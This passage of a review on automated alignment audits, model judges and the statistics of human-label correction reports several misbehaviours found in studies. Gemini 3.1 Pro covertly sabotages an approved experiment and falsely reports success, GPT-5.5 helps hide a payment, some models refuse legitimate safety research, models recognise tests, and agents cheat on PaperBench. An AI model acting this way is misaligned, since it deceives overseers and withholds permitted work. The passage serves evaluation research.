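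A model first expands the description into a fuller account of what the behavior looks like and why it matters. Next it invents scenarios, such as one in which a man says that his cat sends him thoughts and asks how to receive them more clearly. In the third stage, a model plays the man and talks with the model under test for five turns. If a scenario involves tools, such as an email account, the model playing the user also makes up what the tools return.

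Finally, a model judge reads the transcript and scores the behavior from 1 to 10. A model that kindly explained that cats can't send thoughts might get a 2, and one that taught the man exercises for strengthening the connection might get a 9. Bloom repeats this for many scenarios and reports the share of runs that score 7 or higher.

Petri starts from a written instruction for a scenario. A model called the auditor plans the test, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), invents the tools and plays the user. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge then scores the transcript on about 40 measures, such as deception and sycophancy, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

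### Scale and price

Anthropic's first Petri study covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios. Two auditors each ran every scenario once, which gave 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored every transcript. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for delusional sycophancy, sabotage when instructed, self-preservation and favoritism toward themselves. They ran each model 300 times per behavior, for a total of 19,200 runs.

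Designing and generating all four of Bloom's tests took a few days, whereas AISI needed five months to build the Zero Energy range. Zero Energy is a working computer network, while Bloom's environments are text that a model generates during the test. Relying on generated text limits what Bloom can test. Gupta and colleagues advise against using it to check whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, and it can't show how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences. So automated audits can reduce the cost of testing how models tend to behave much more than the cost of testing what they can do.

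*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit costs between $0.83 and $1.53, depending on the model under test. That is slightly less than the average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. At those prices, the 362 audits in Petri 2.0 would cost between $300 and $554 per model. The figures exclude the cost of the judge and come from audits in which the auditor could not go back and try again, so a full audit would cost more.

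Reading the transcripts by hand would cost far more than producing them. At ten minutes each, 362 transcripts would take a person about 60 hours, or about $7,200 at TasteVal's salary rate. Most of the saving therefore depends on how much an evaluator can trust the judge.

A university group or a small government institute can afford to repeat an audit on every new version of a model, since auditing 25 versions a year would cost less than $14,000, excluding grading. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Testing successive versions in the same way can reveal that a new one behaves worse. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

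### Failures the audits have found

In Petri's first study, models worked as agents in fictional companies and came across evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some tried to report the company to outsiders, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that these models were following a familiar story rather than trying to prevent harm. Anthropic had seen models report wrongdoing in earlier tests, but Petri made it easy to change one detail of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing.

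In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to search for serious failures in models from six companies, and read the transcripts themselves. An earlier study using a few simulated corporate scenarios had found models that would blackmail people. The new search found four other kinds of failure.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment its managers have approved. In that role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid its actions in 11 of them. In one run, it zeroed out data that the experiment needed and then reported that everything had gone well. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a startup founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself by deleting it from the company's records, though it later refused to falsify the board's minutes.

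Ten of the twelve models never interfered secretly in the sabotage scenario, but each was run only 20 times, so any one of them could still do so up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean they did not find a version of the scenario in which it would interfere.

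These studies show that a small team can try far more situations than it could build by hand. None of them gave human auditors the same models and the same amount of time, so they do not prove that people would have missed the failures.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. The models objected, for example, to work that would make an AI system less inclined to protect itself. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers themselves format text that described the test scenarios.

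### Known problems the audits missed

To learn how much an audit misses, researchers need models whose problems they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the habit. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its habit.

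| What the investigator could use | Attempts that identified the habit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of text | 58.0% |

Petri's transcripts helped the investigator recognize some habits and hindered it with others. It recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. For a habit related to animal welfare, it succeeded 37 times with the transcripts and 60 times without them. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage. The study used Petri's first version and a small model as the investigator, so a newer setup might do better. However, the investigator was allowed ten guesses, which is generous.

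Bloom did much better when Gupta and colleagues specified the behavior to look for. They gave models secret instructions to behave in one of ten unusual ways, and Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the original in nine cases. The tenth behavior was self-promotion, which the original model showed about as much as the altered one. This test was easier because nobody had trained the models to hide the behavior. Even so, the difference suggests that automated audits are better at measuring known problems than at discovering unknown ones.

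Anthropic acknowledges that its first 111 scenarios could not cover many unusual situations, and that using current AI models as auditors limits what the tests can find. It has added 70 scenarios and asked outsiders to contribute more. More scenarios may not expose a model that misbehaves only when it is confident nobody will catch it. Souly and colleagues name this as a gap in their own results.

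### How often the judge agrees with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure is plausibly between about 0.75 and 0.93. The researchers also picked transcripts from across the range of scores, which makes agreement look better than it would in a batch where nearly every score is low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which gave both models an advantage.

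Petri's judge has been checked less. Ahlqvist and colleagues labeled 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the model suspected a test. A judge that scored only this measure agreed with the human labels better than Petri's standard judge, which scores all its measures at once. Scoring every measure separately would cost more because the judge would have to read each transcript about 40 times. The researchers did not check Petri's overall score for worrying behavior against human labels.

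Judges also raise false alarms. In the AISI study, the judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. Researchers reviewed some of the flagged transcripts and found that all of these were false alarms, usually because the model had given a sensible reason for doing the work less than perfectly. Anthropic, which calls the results of its first study "both very provisional and extremely valuable", deals with such errors by using the scores as a guide to which transcripts people should read. Reading the flagged transcripts catches false alarms, but not cases the judge failed to flag.

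### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness makes every result harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of AISI's runs when it could reason before acting, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. These figures don't show how often suspicion changed what the models did, since they often went on to treat the scenario as real. The figures may also miss runs in which a model suspected a test but didn't say so.

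Souly and colleagues separate two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The surroundings may look fake, for instance because a tool returns implausible results, or the task itself may be unusual. To test the surroundings alone, they took ordinary tasks from their own use of Claude Code, reran them in their simulation, and showed models the real and simulated transcripts side by side. The best model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models they tested could tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work. That may be unavoidable, and the researchers argue that it matters less if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use.

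In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a separate model that checks each of the auditor's moves and requires a rewrite if the move looks unrealistic. Researchers also revised the scenarios by hand. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion by a median of 47%. But they also made opportunities to misbehave appear later and among more routine material, and some models missed them. A lower score for taking drastic action could therefore mean that a model missed the opportunity.

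Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic by using more computing. For each of the auditor's moves, their method produces 12 drafts. The model under test criticizes the drafts and chooses the one that looks most like real use. The researchers then show that model the finished audit alongside a real transcript and measure how often it mistakes the audit for the real one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time.

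| Model tested | Price of a standard audit | Price with refinement | Standard audit mistaken for real | Refined audit mistaken for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | $19.20 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | $33.80 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | $28.00 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | $23.90 | 14% | 23% |

The prices for refined audits assume that the software reuses text efficiently. The version used in the study did not, and its audits cost between $30 and $79 each. Even at the lower prices, 362 refined audits would cost between about $7,000 and $12,000 per model, and every model in the table would still usually recognize the test. The extra realism also made some audits drift from the behavior they were supposed to test, most of all with GPT-5.5.

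When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer audits instead, they found more worrying behavior, but the audits looked less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as many failures as possible, and refinement for evaluators who worry that a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. Refinement has a weakness in that case, because the model being tested helps design the test. The researchers saw no sign that any model had exploited this.

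Audits can also use real materials. Dish, an addition to Petri that Meridian Labs developed with AISI, runs the model inside software that customers use, such as Claude Code, with that software's actual system prompt and tools. In coding scenarios, Dish raised the share of audits that Sonnet 4.6 mistook for real use from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's share rose only from 2% to 3%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that start from the transcript of a real coding session, so the auditor doesn't have to invent the beginning.

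An unrealistic test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Refinement increased worrying behavior in both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite audits of Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut sabotage to nearly zero. In Lynch and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged more than any other model and most often said it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show whether the suspicion contributed, so an overseer can't assume that such a model would be safer, or more dangerous, in real use.

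### Better scores without better behavior

Companies use audits to decide what to correct in training, and a model may then improve on the test without improving elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. Training a model on cases similar to a test raised its score on that test but did not improve its results on separate audits. Other kinds of training generalized better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training looked quite different from the test.

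Petri's scenarios are public, so a company could train on them, deliberately or not, and get a higher score that is poor evidence of how its model behaves elsewhere. Cheap audits partly solve this, because an outside evaluator can use Bloom to generate scenarios the company has never seen. A model might still learn to recognize the style of Bloom's tests. Gupta and colleagues already saw high rates of evaluation awareness in newer Claude models, and they warn that the rates could rise if Bloom's tests end up in training data.

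The failures Lynch and colleagues found are consistent with this gap. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but several later Claude models interfered with the experiment in the new scenario. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5, though they told the team each time. The scenarios differ too much to show how much of the earlier improvement carried over.

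### Comparing companies and auditing from outside

A common set of scenarios also lets evaluators compare models from different companies. In Petri 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and then misleading users about them. Anthropic designed this comparison, and its own model did well. However, it used auditors from two companies and judges from three, which makes simple favoritism less likely.

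The choice of auditor can change the results substantially. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The altered model scored about six points higher than the original when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only one point higher when GPT-5 did. In another test, the ranking of four Claude models changed with how much the evaluating model reasoned, although Sonnet 4.5 nearly always showed the least bias toward itself. An overseer who wants to compare companies or successive versions therefore has to keep the auditor and its settings the same, and retest older models when a stronger auditor comes out.

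Anthropic says it gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a joint project with AISI. Research on Petri still depends partly on Anthropic, which provided most of the computing for Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments and employs one of the two senior researchers. At the prices they paid, refined audits of four models on 149 scenarios cost about $27,000, which many small groups could not easily afford.

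Access also affects outside audits. Anthropic ran its first study entirely through a public interface, so other groups can run the same kind of audit without a company's permission. However, AISI could read the full reasoning of the Claude models it tested but not GPT-5's. It recorded no cases of GPT-5 voicing suspicion that it was being tested, but this may only be because the suspicion appeared in reasoning AISI could not see. A bigger budget would not have solved this, because OpenAI decides who can read its models' reasoning.

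## Model judges in place of experts in PaperBench and medicine

Researchers have checked the judges in automated audits against only a few dozen human-graded transcripts. They have tested model judges more extensively in medicine and in grading attempts to replicate research, sometimes against thousands of expert decisions. These judges work from a rubric, a list of specific criteria weighted by importance. An expert writes the criteria for a good answer, and the model decides whether the answer meets each one instead of judging the whole answer at once.

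### From a research paper to 8,316 criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without using the papers' original code. Each paper has a rubric that divides the work into main contributions, then into smaller and smaller parts. The smallest parts are criteria that a grader can pass or fail, such as whether the agent's code sorts a certain number into 32 bins as the paper describes. The rubrics contain 8,316 of these criteria, each made small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes.

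The score for each part is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has two parts, code with a weight of 3 and results with a weight of 1. If an agent meets three of four equally weighted criteria for the code and none for the results, its score is (3 × 75% + 1 × 0%) / 4, or about 56%.

A 12-hour attempt at one PaperBench paper by an agent running on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 in API use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours to grade one attempt. At $100 an hour, that would cost $1,200, three times as much as the attempt. Their model judge, which runs on the smaller o3-mini, grades an attempt for about $66. At these rates, grading all 646 attempts in the study would cost about $43,000 with the model and $775,000 with experts, who would need nearly four years of full-time work.

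The rubrics still required experts. The researchers wrote each one with an author of the original paper, which took many tens of hours. If each took 50 hours, the 20 rubrics would cost $100,000 at the same hourly rate. The researchers also tried using models, but even those as strong as o1 struggled to write reliable rubrics from start to finish.

### How often the PaperBench judge is right

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their decisions with the judge's. They report three measures. Suppose that an expert finds 40 of 100 criteria met, while the judge passes 50, including 36 of the expert's 40. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct, 36/50 or 0.72. Recall is the share of truly met criteria that the judge passes, 36/40 or 0.90. F1 combines the two:

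F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.80. A judge can't get a high F1 by passing nearly everything, which lowers precision, or by passing only the most obvious cases, which lowers recall.

With o3-mini as the judge, precision, recall and F1 each averaged 0.83 across the five papers. The table gives F1 for several judges, overall and for three kinds of criteria.

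| Judge | Cost per paper | Overall | Code is correct | Code ran successfully | Results match the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Spending more than $66 barely improved accuracy, and GPT-4o cost more than o3-mini and was less accurate. All four models did best at checking results. The researchers run the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, so the judge can compare the output with the paper. But to decide whether code is correct, the judge has to work out what the code would do by reading it.

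The o3-mini judge was wrong about roughly 17% of criteria, and such errors don't necessarily cancel out. If the judge is equally likely to be wrong about met and unmet criteria, and all criteria have the same weight, an attempt that meets 20% of its criteria would score about 30% (0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 17%). One that meets 40% would score about 43%. The judge would rank the two attempts correctly but overstate both scores, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 13.

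The test treats the human grades as correct, so it can't show how often two experts would disagree. It also covers only five papers and no attempts designed to fool the judge.

Starace and colleagues also tried to make grading cheaper. A reduced version of the benchmark grades only what the agent wrote, without running its code, at $10 a paper. For o1, scores on this version correlated at only 0.48 with scores on the full one. In another experiment, the judge graded groups of criteria together. This cut the cost of grading one attempt tenfold with only a slight loss of accuracy, but the researchers saw the method perform badly in other cases.

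### Rubrics written by a model

In medicine, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could also write the rubrics. The study evaluated Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's AI agent that listens to a medical visit and updates the patient's electronic record. It used 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic.

For each case, two clinicians separately compared three to five of the agent's notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. A model then used each rubric to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. Of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians wrote, 3,060 passed, and the study used two per case.

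OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each case from the same material, but its rubrics didn't have to pass this check. An accepted rubric took a clinician an average of 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour. An o3 rubric cost about $0.02.

The researchers then had seven successive versions of Hyperscribe write ten notes for each case. A model scored every note on all three rubrics, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau:

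tau = (pairs of notes in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten notes form 45 pairs. If two rubrics order 32 pairs the same way and 13 the opposite way, tau is 0.42. The table gives the median tau over all cases.

| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
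| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. More structured output | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Separate handling of note sections | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer AI models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' rubrics less than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. In the last three, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other, or better, but mostly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other than before. Average tau between clinicians' rubrics fell from about 0.53 to 0.41, while tau between o3's rubrics and the clinicians' rose only from 0.38 to 0.44. Once most notes score near the maximum, their order depends on small differences.

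Shah and colleagues conclude that cheap rubrics suit routine checks of a system that already works well. But a faulty update could bring back the wide differences in quality of the first four versions, where o3's rubrics did clearly worse.

The study also doesn't fully measure how well a model can replace a clinician. A model applied all the rubrics, so the results show whether the rubrics agree when a model uses them, but not whether clinicians would have given the same scores. The rubrics covered how faithfully a note recorded the visit, but not whether the treatment was right. Clinicians said treatment plans were among the hardest things to turn into criteria. Canvas Medical paid for the work and employs several of the researchers.

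Replacing the clinicians would also reduce the total cost by much less than a factor of 1,000. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports 919 hours of clinicians' time, worth about $92,000, and about $25,000 in computing, most of it for writing and scoring notes. Using only o3's rubrics would cut the total from about $117,000 to $25,000, less than a fivefold saving. The clinicians' rubrics can also be reused, so their cost per version would fall from about $13,000 over the seven versions to about $1,300 over 70.

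### How well physicians agree with each other

A model judge can't agree closely with physicians who disagree among themselves. OpenAI's HealthBench has the most evidence on this. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench covers 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, and that its usual grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

HealthBench measures agreement by macro F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) defines as the plain average of the F1 for criteria that an answer meets and the F1 for those it doesn't. Physicians judged 77% of HealthBench's criteria to be met. A grader that marked every criterion as met would therefore be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

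GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, note that agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians. By this measure the model does about as well as another physician, though that is a modest standard. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases in the paper, each of which is one criterion applied to one answer. They mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones.

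Clearer test cases might prevent some of this disagreement in human labels. When a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

How well a model grader compares with physicians also depends on which physicians are used. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.89, while the model grader reached 0.76. The grader's score is higher than GPT-4.1's on HealthBench but well below the physicians'. The human figure may not be typical, because it comes from only two physicians.

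*ClinConsensus*, which tests Chinese medical models, compared the decisions of two large groups of physicians. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, was below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models whose answers produced the most agreement, and in about 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Human labels may therefore be a less reliable standard for some models than for others.

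### Serious errors that leave the score unchanged

All these comparisons measure how well a model applies the criteria it is given, but a rubric can also lack the criterion that matters. In one example from *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the recommended dose in an answer by a factor of 100, and the dangerous answer received practically the same score as the original.

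The researchers had o3 answer medical questions and another model insert one error into each answer. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. A model then graded both versions with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs and concluded in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. On three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, adding the error often left the score unchanged.

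A more accurate judge would not solve this problem, because a judge can agree with physicians on every criterion and still give a high score to a dangerous answer. If no criterion covers the dose, a physician who applied the rubric faithfully would give the same score as the model. But a physician who read the whole answer and could object to anything in it might notice the error.

Farrow and colleagues found that specific criteria help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Using 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from another dataset, they measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. On the most difficult errors, detailed rubrics achieved 79%. Removing the criteria that check specific facts lowered this to 66% and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

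Adding a rubric criterion for a particular error helps the judge catch it, but someone has to foresee the error. The researchers also had a model check answers against outside sources, which caught some errors that the rubrics missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so a person would have to review what they flag.

### Software fixes that pass the tests

Automatic graders can also miss what an expert would notice. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, and an agent succeeds if its change passes the project's tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and decided whether they would accept it or ask for revisions.

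The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure to adjust for inconsistency between reviewers, so a 34% approval rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores. The reviewers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

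Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the original problem. METR converts the results into a time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is about 50 minutes based on the tests but 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments, although METR considers these estimates rough.

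The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human changes. Their true approval rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that AI cannot write acceptable changes. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

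The study provides no direct evidence about model judges because its grader was a set of tests. A model judge could look for poor style or unmet standards, but someone would still have to measure how often maintainers agreed with it. Tests can also reject valid solutions, as CORE-Bench's automatic grader did. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI attributes this to tests that developers wrote to check one particular change. In METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests, maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution in only one of 27 tasks.

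### What else can change a judge's score

Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Apertus-70B, on medical material, and its score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. After they adjusted for answer length, the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6. Bias in the judge doesn't fully explain the effect of length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion and may be more complete. Even so, a company could raise its model's score by making the answers wordier.

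When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count the result as a tie if its choice changes. This prevents a consistent bias toward the first or second answer from deciding the winner, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

Judges may also favor answers from their own model or a related one, so the researchers report results from several judges separately. In one test, the researchers compared their trained version of Apertus with Google's MedGemma. Apertus won 41.4% of the time when the judge was Gemma 4, which is related to MedGemma, and 28.9% when the judge was Qwen 3.8, from a different company. If Gemma 4 had favored MedGemma, Apertus would probably have won less often with Gemma 4 as the judge than with Qwen 3.8.

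The choice of judge therefore changed the result by 12.5 points without any sign of favoritism. It can also affect which model appears to win. Another of the team's models beat MedGemma 58.8% of the time with Gemma 4 as judge and 52.8% with Qwen, and the second figure is too close to 50% to show a real lead. A company that could choose its judge after seeing the results could pick the more flattering one.

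A ranking can look stable even when many individual grades change. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations in *JHealthBench-L* for use in Japan, where a directly translated criterion might require another country's emergency number or drugs. The adapted and translated versions ranked 18 models similarly, with a tau of 0.82, but 17.7% of the grades on the modified criteria changed. Some of that change came from the judge's inconsistency, which the researchers put at 7.3%.

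### Where a model judge is good enough

Model judges are most useful when they compare many attempts at the same kind of task against specific criteria that an expert has written or checked. In *LiveMedBench*, scores from a judge without a rubric correlated at only 0.26 with physicians' scores, and adding a rubric raised this to 0.54. Comparisons between versions of a product can also be useful even if a fair number of grades are wrong, provided the judge makes similar errors on each version.

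The judge also needs access to the evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge that only reads a transcript may be unable to tell whether an agent really changed a file or database. PaperBench partly avoids this by running the agent's code before grading. Other judges are agents that open files, run programs or search for sources before deciding. This adds to the cost, and in the survey's comparisons such judges did not consistently do better than simpler ones. However, those comparisons mostly tested whether judges agreed with people's preferences, not whether they could find missing evidence.

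Model judges are poorly suited to deciding alone whether a particular answer is safe. Two judges that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used to check medical training data found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These samples are tiny, but the results fit those of Farrow and colleagues. The *MeditronFO* judge agreed with clinicians about which of two answers was safer only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Clinicians' agreement with each other was also 0.31, so replacing the judge with one clinician would not settle which answer is safer.

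Like shortened benchmarks, model judges must produce accurate scores as well as correct rankings when safeguards depend on a score reaching a fixed level. An agent may also try to deceive its grader. In PaperBench, agents used forbidden sources such as the original authors' code in 10 of 646 runs. The researchers caught them with a simple text search followed by human review, not with the model judge. An overseer who expects cheating would have to test the judge on attempts designed to fool it before relying on its grades.

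## How much human checking a model judge can replace

An evaluator can use a model judge that makes mistakes if people also grade some of the answers and the evaluator corrects for the difference between their grades and the judge's. How much money this saves depends on how many human grades the correction needs.

### Correcting the judge's scores

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People then grade a random sample of 500 more and pass 62% of them, while the judge passes 68% of the same 500. The judge was 6 points too generous on the sample, so the evaluator lowers its 70% to 64%. As a formula,

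corrected score = average judge score on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

This removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause. But the sample is small, and if the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with the human ones, the corrected score can be less precise than the human grades alone. Evaluators can prevent this by multiplying every judge score by a weight that is close to zero for an uninformative judge.

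Write h for the human score of an answer and j for the judge's. If the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers, their average has no sampling error, and all the remaining error comes from the n answers that people labeled:

variance = Var(h − wj) / n = [Var(h) − 2w·Cov(h, j) + w²·Var(j)] / n

The weight that minimizes the variance of the estimate is w = Cov(h, j) / Var(j), where h is the human score and j is the judge's score. The variance is then Var(h)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between h and j, and n is the number of human labels. Human labels alone would give Var(h)/n, so adding the judge's scores reduces the variance as much as having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels.

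If a model judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with human labels, combining them with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate as precise as about 1,960 human labels would give alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent is 1,333 labels, and a tenfold gain requires a correlation of about 0.95. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when each answer either passes or fails, no other unbiased method gives a more precise estimate from the same randomly chosen labels.

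At PaperBench's prices, an expert who spends 15 minutes on a criterion at $100 an hour costs $25, while the o3-mini judge costs about 16 cents per criterion. If the correlation between the judge's and experts' grades were 0.7, an evaluator could match the precision of 1,000 expert labels by having the judge grade 10,000 criteria and experts grade about 535. This would cut the cost from $25,000 to about $15,000.

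### The factor-of-two theorem

Dorner and colleagues' main result limits how many human labels a judge can save when it is no more accurate than the model it grades. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and let a be the share on which the judge agrees with the human label. If a is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so no correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers.

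The proof assumes that every answer is right or wrong, that the human labels are correct, and that the evaluator picks the answers to label at random. It covers only unbiased corrections that use the verdicts alone, not patterns in the questions. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for the weighted correction described above.

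The limit exists because a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least as many. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of those 1,000 answers correctly. How much the judge helps depends on which 100 answers it grades incorrectly.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Wrong answers it catches | Right answers it rejects | 1,000 labels do the work of |
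|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects 100 right answers | 100 | 100 | 1,800 |
| It errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers | 90 | 90 | 1,640 |
| It passes half of the wrong answers | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| It passes everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the best case, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct, and a person has to find out which. All four judges agree with people 90% of the time, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how many human labels a judge can replace.

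A more accurate judge can replace more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model being evaluated, it can cut the number of human labels needed to as little as a quarter. Cutting it to a tenth requires a judge that makes no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

In safety tests, the theorem can apply even when the judge is more capable than the model being tested. The score is usually the share of runs in which the model behaves well. If that share is 99%, the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people between 50% and 99% of the time. This includes even a judge that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones, because it agrees with people 98.9% of the time. Using it would make a set of human labels as informative as a set 1.7 times as large.

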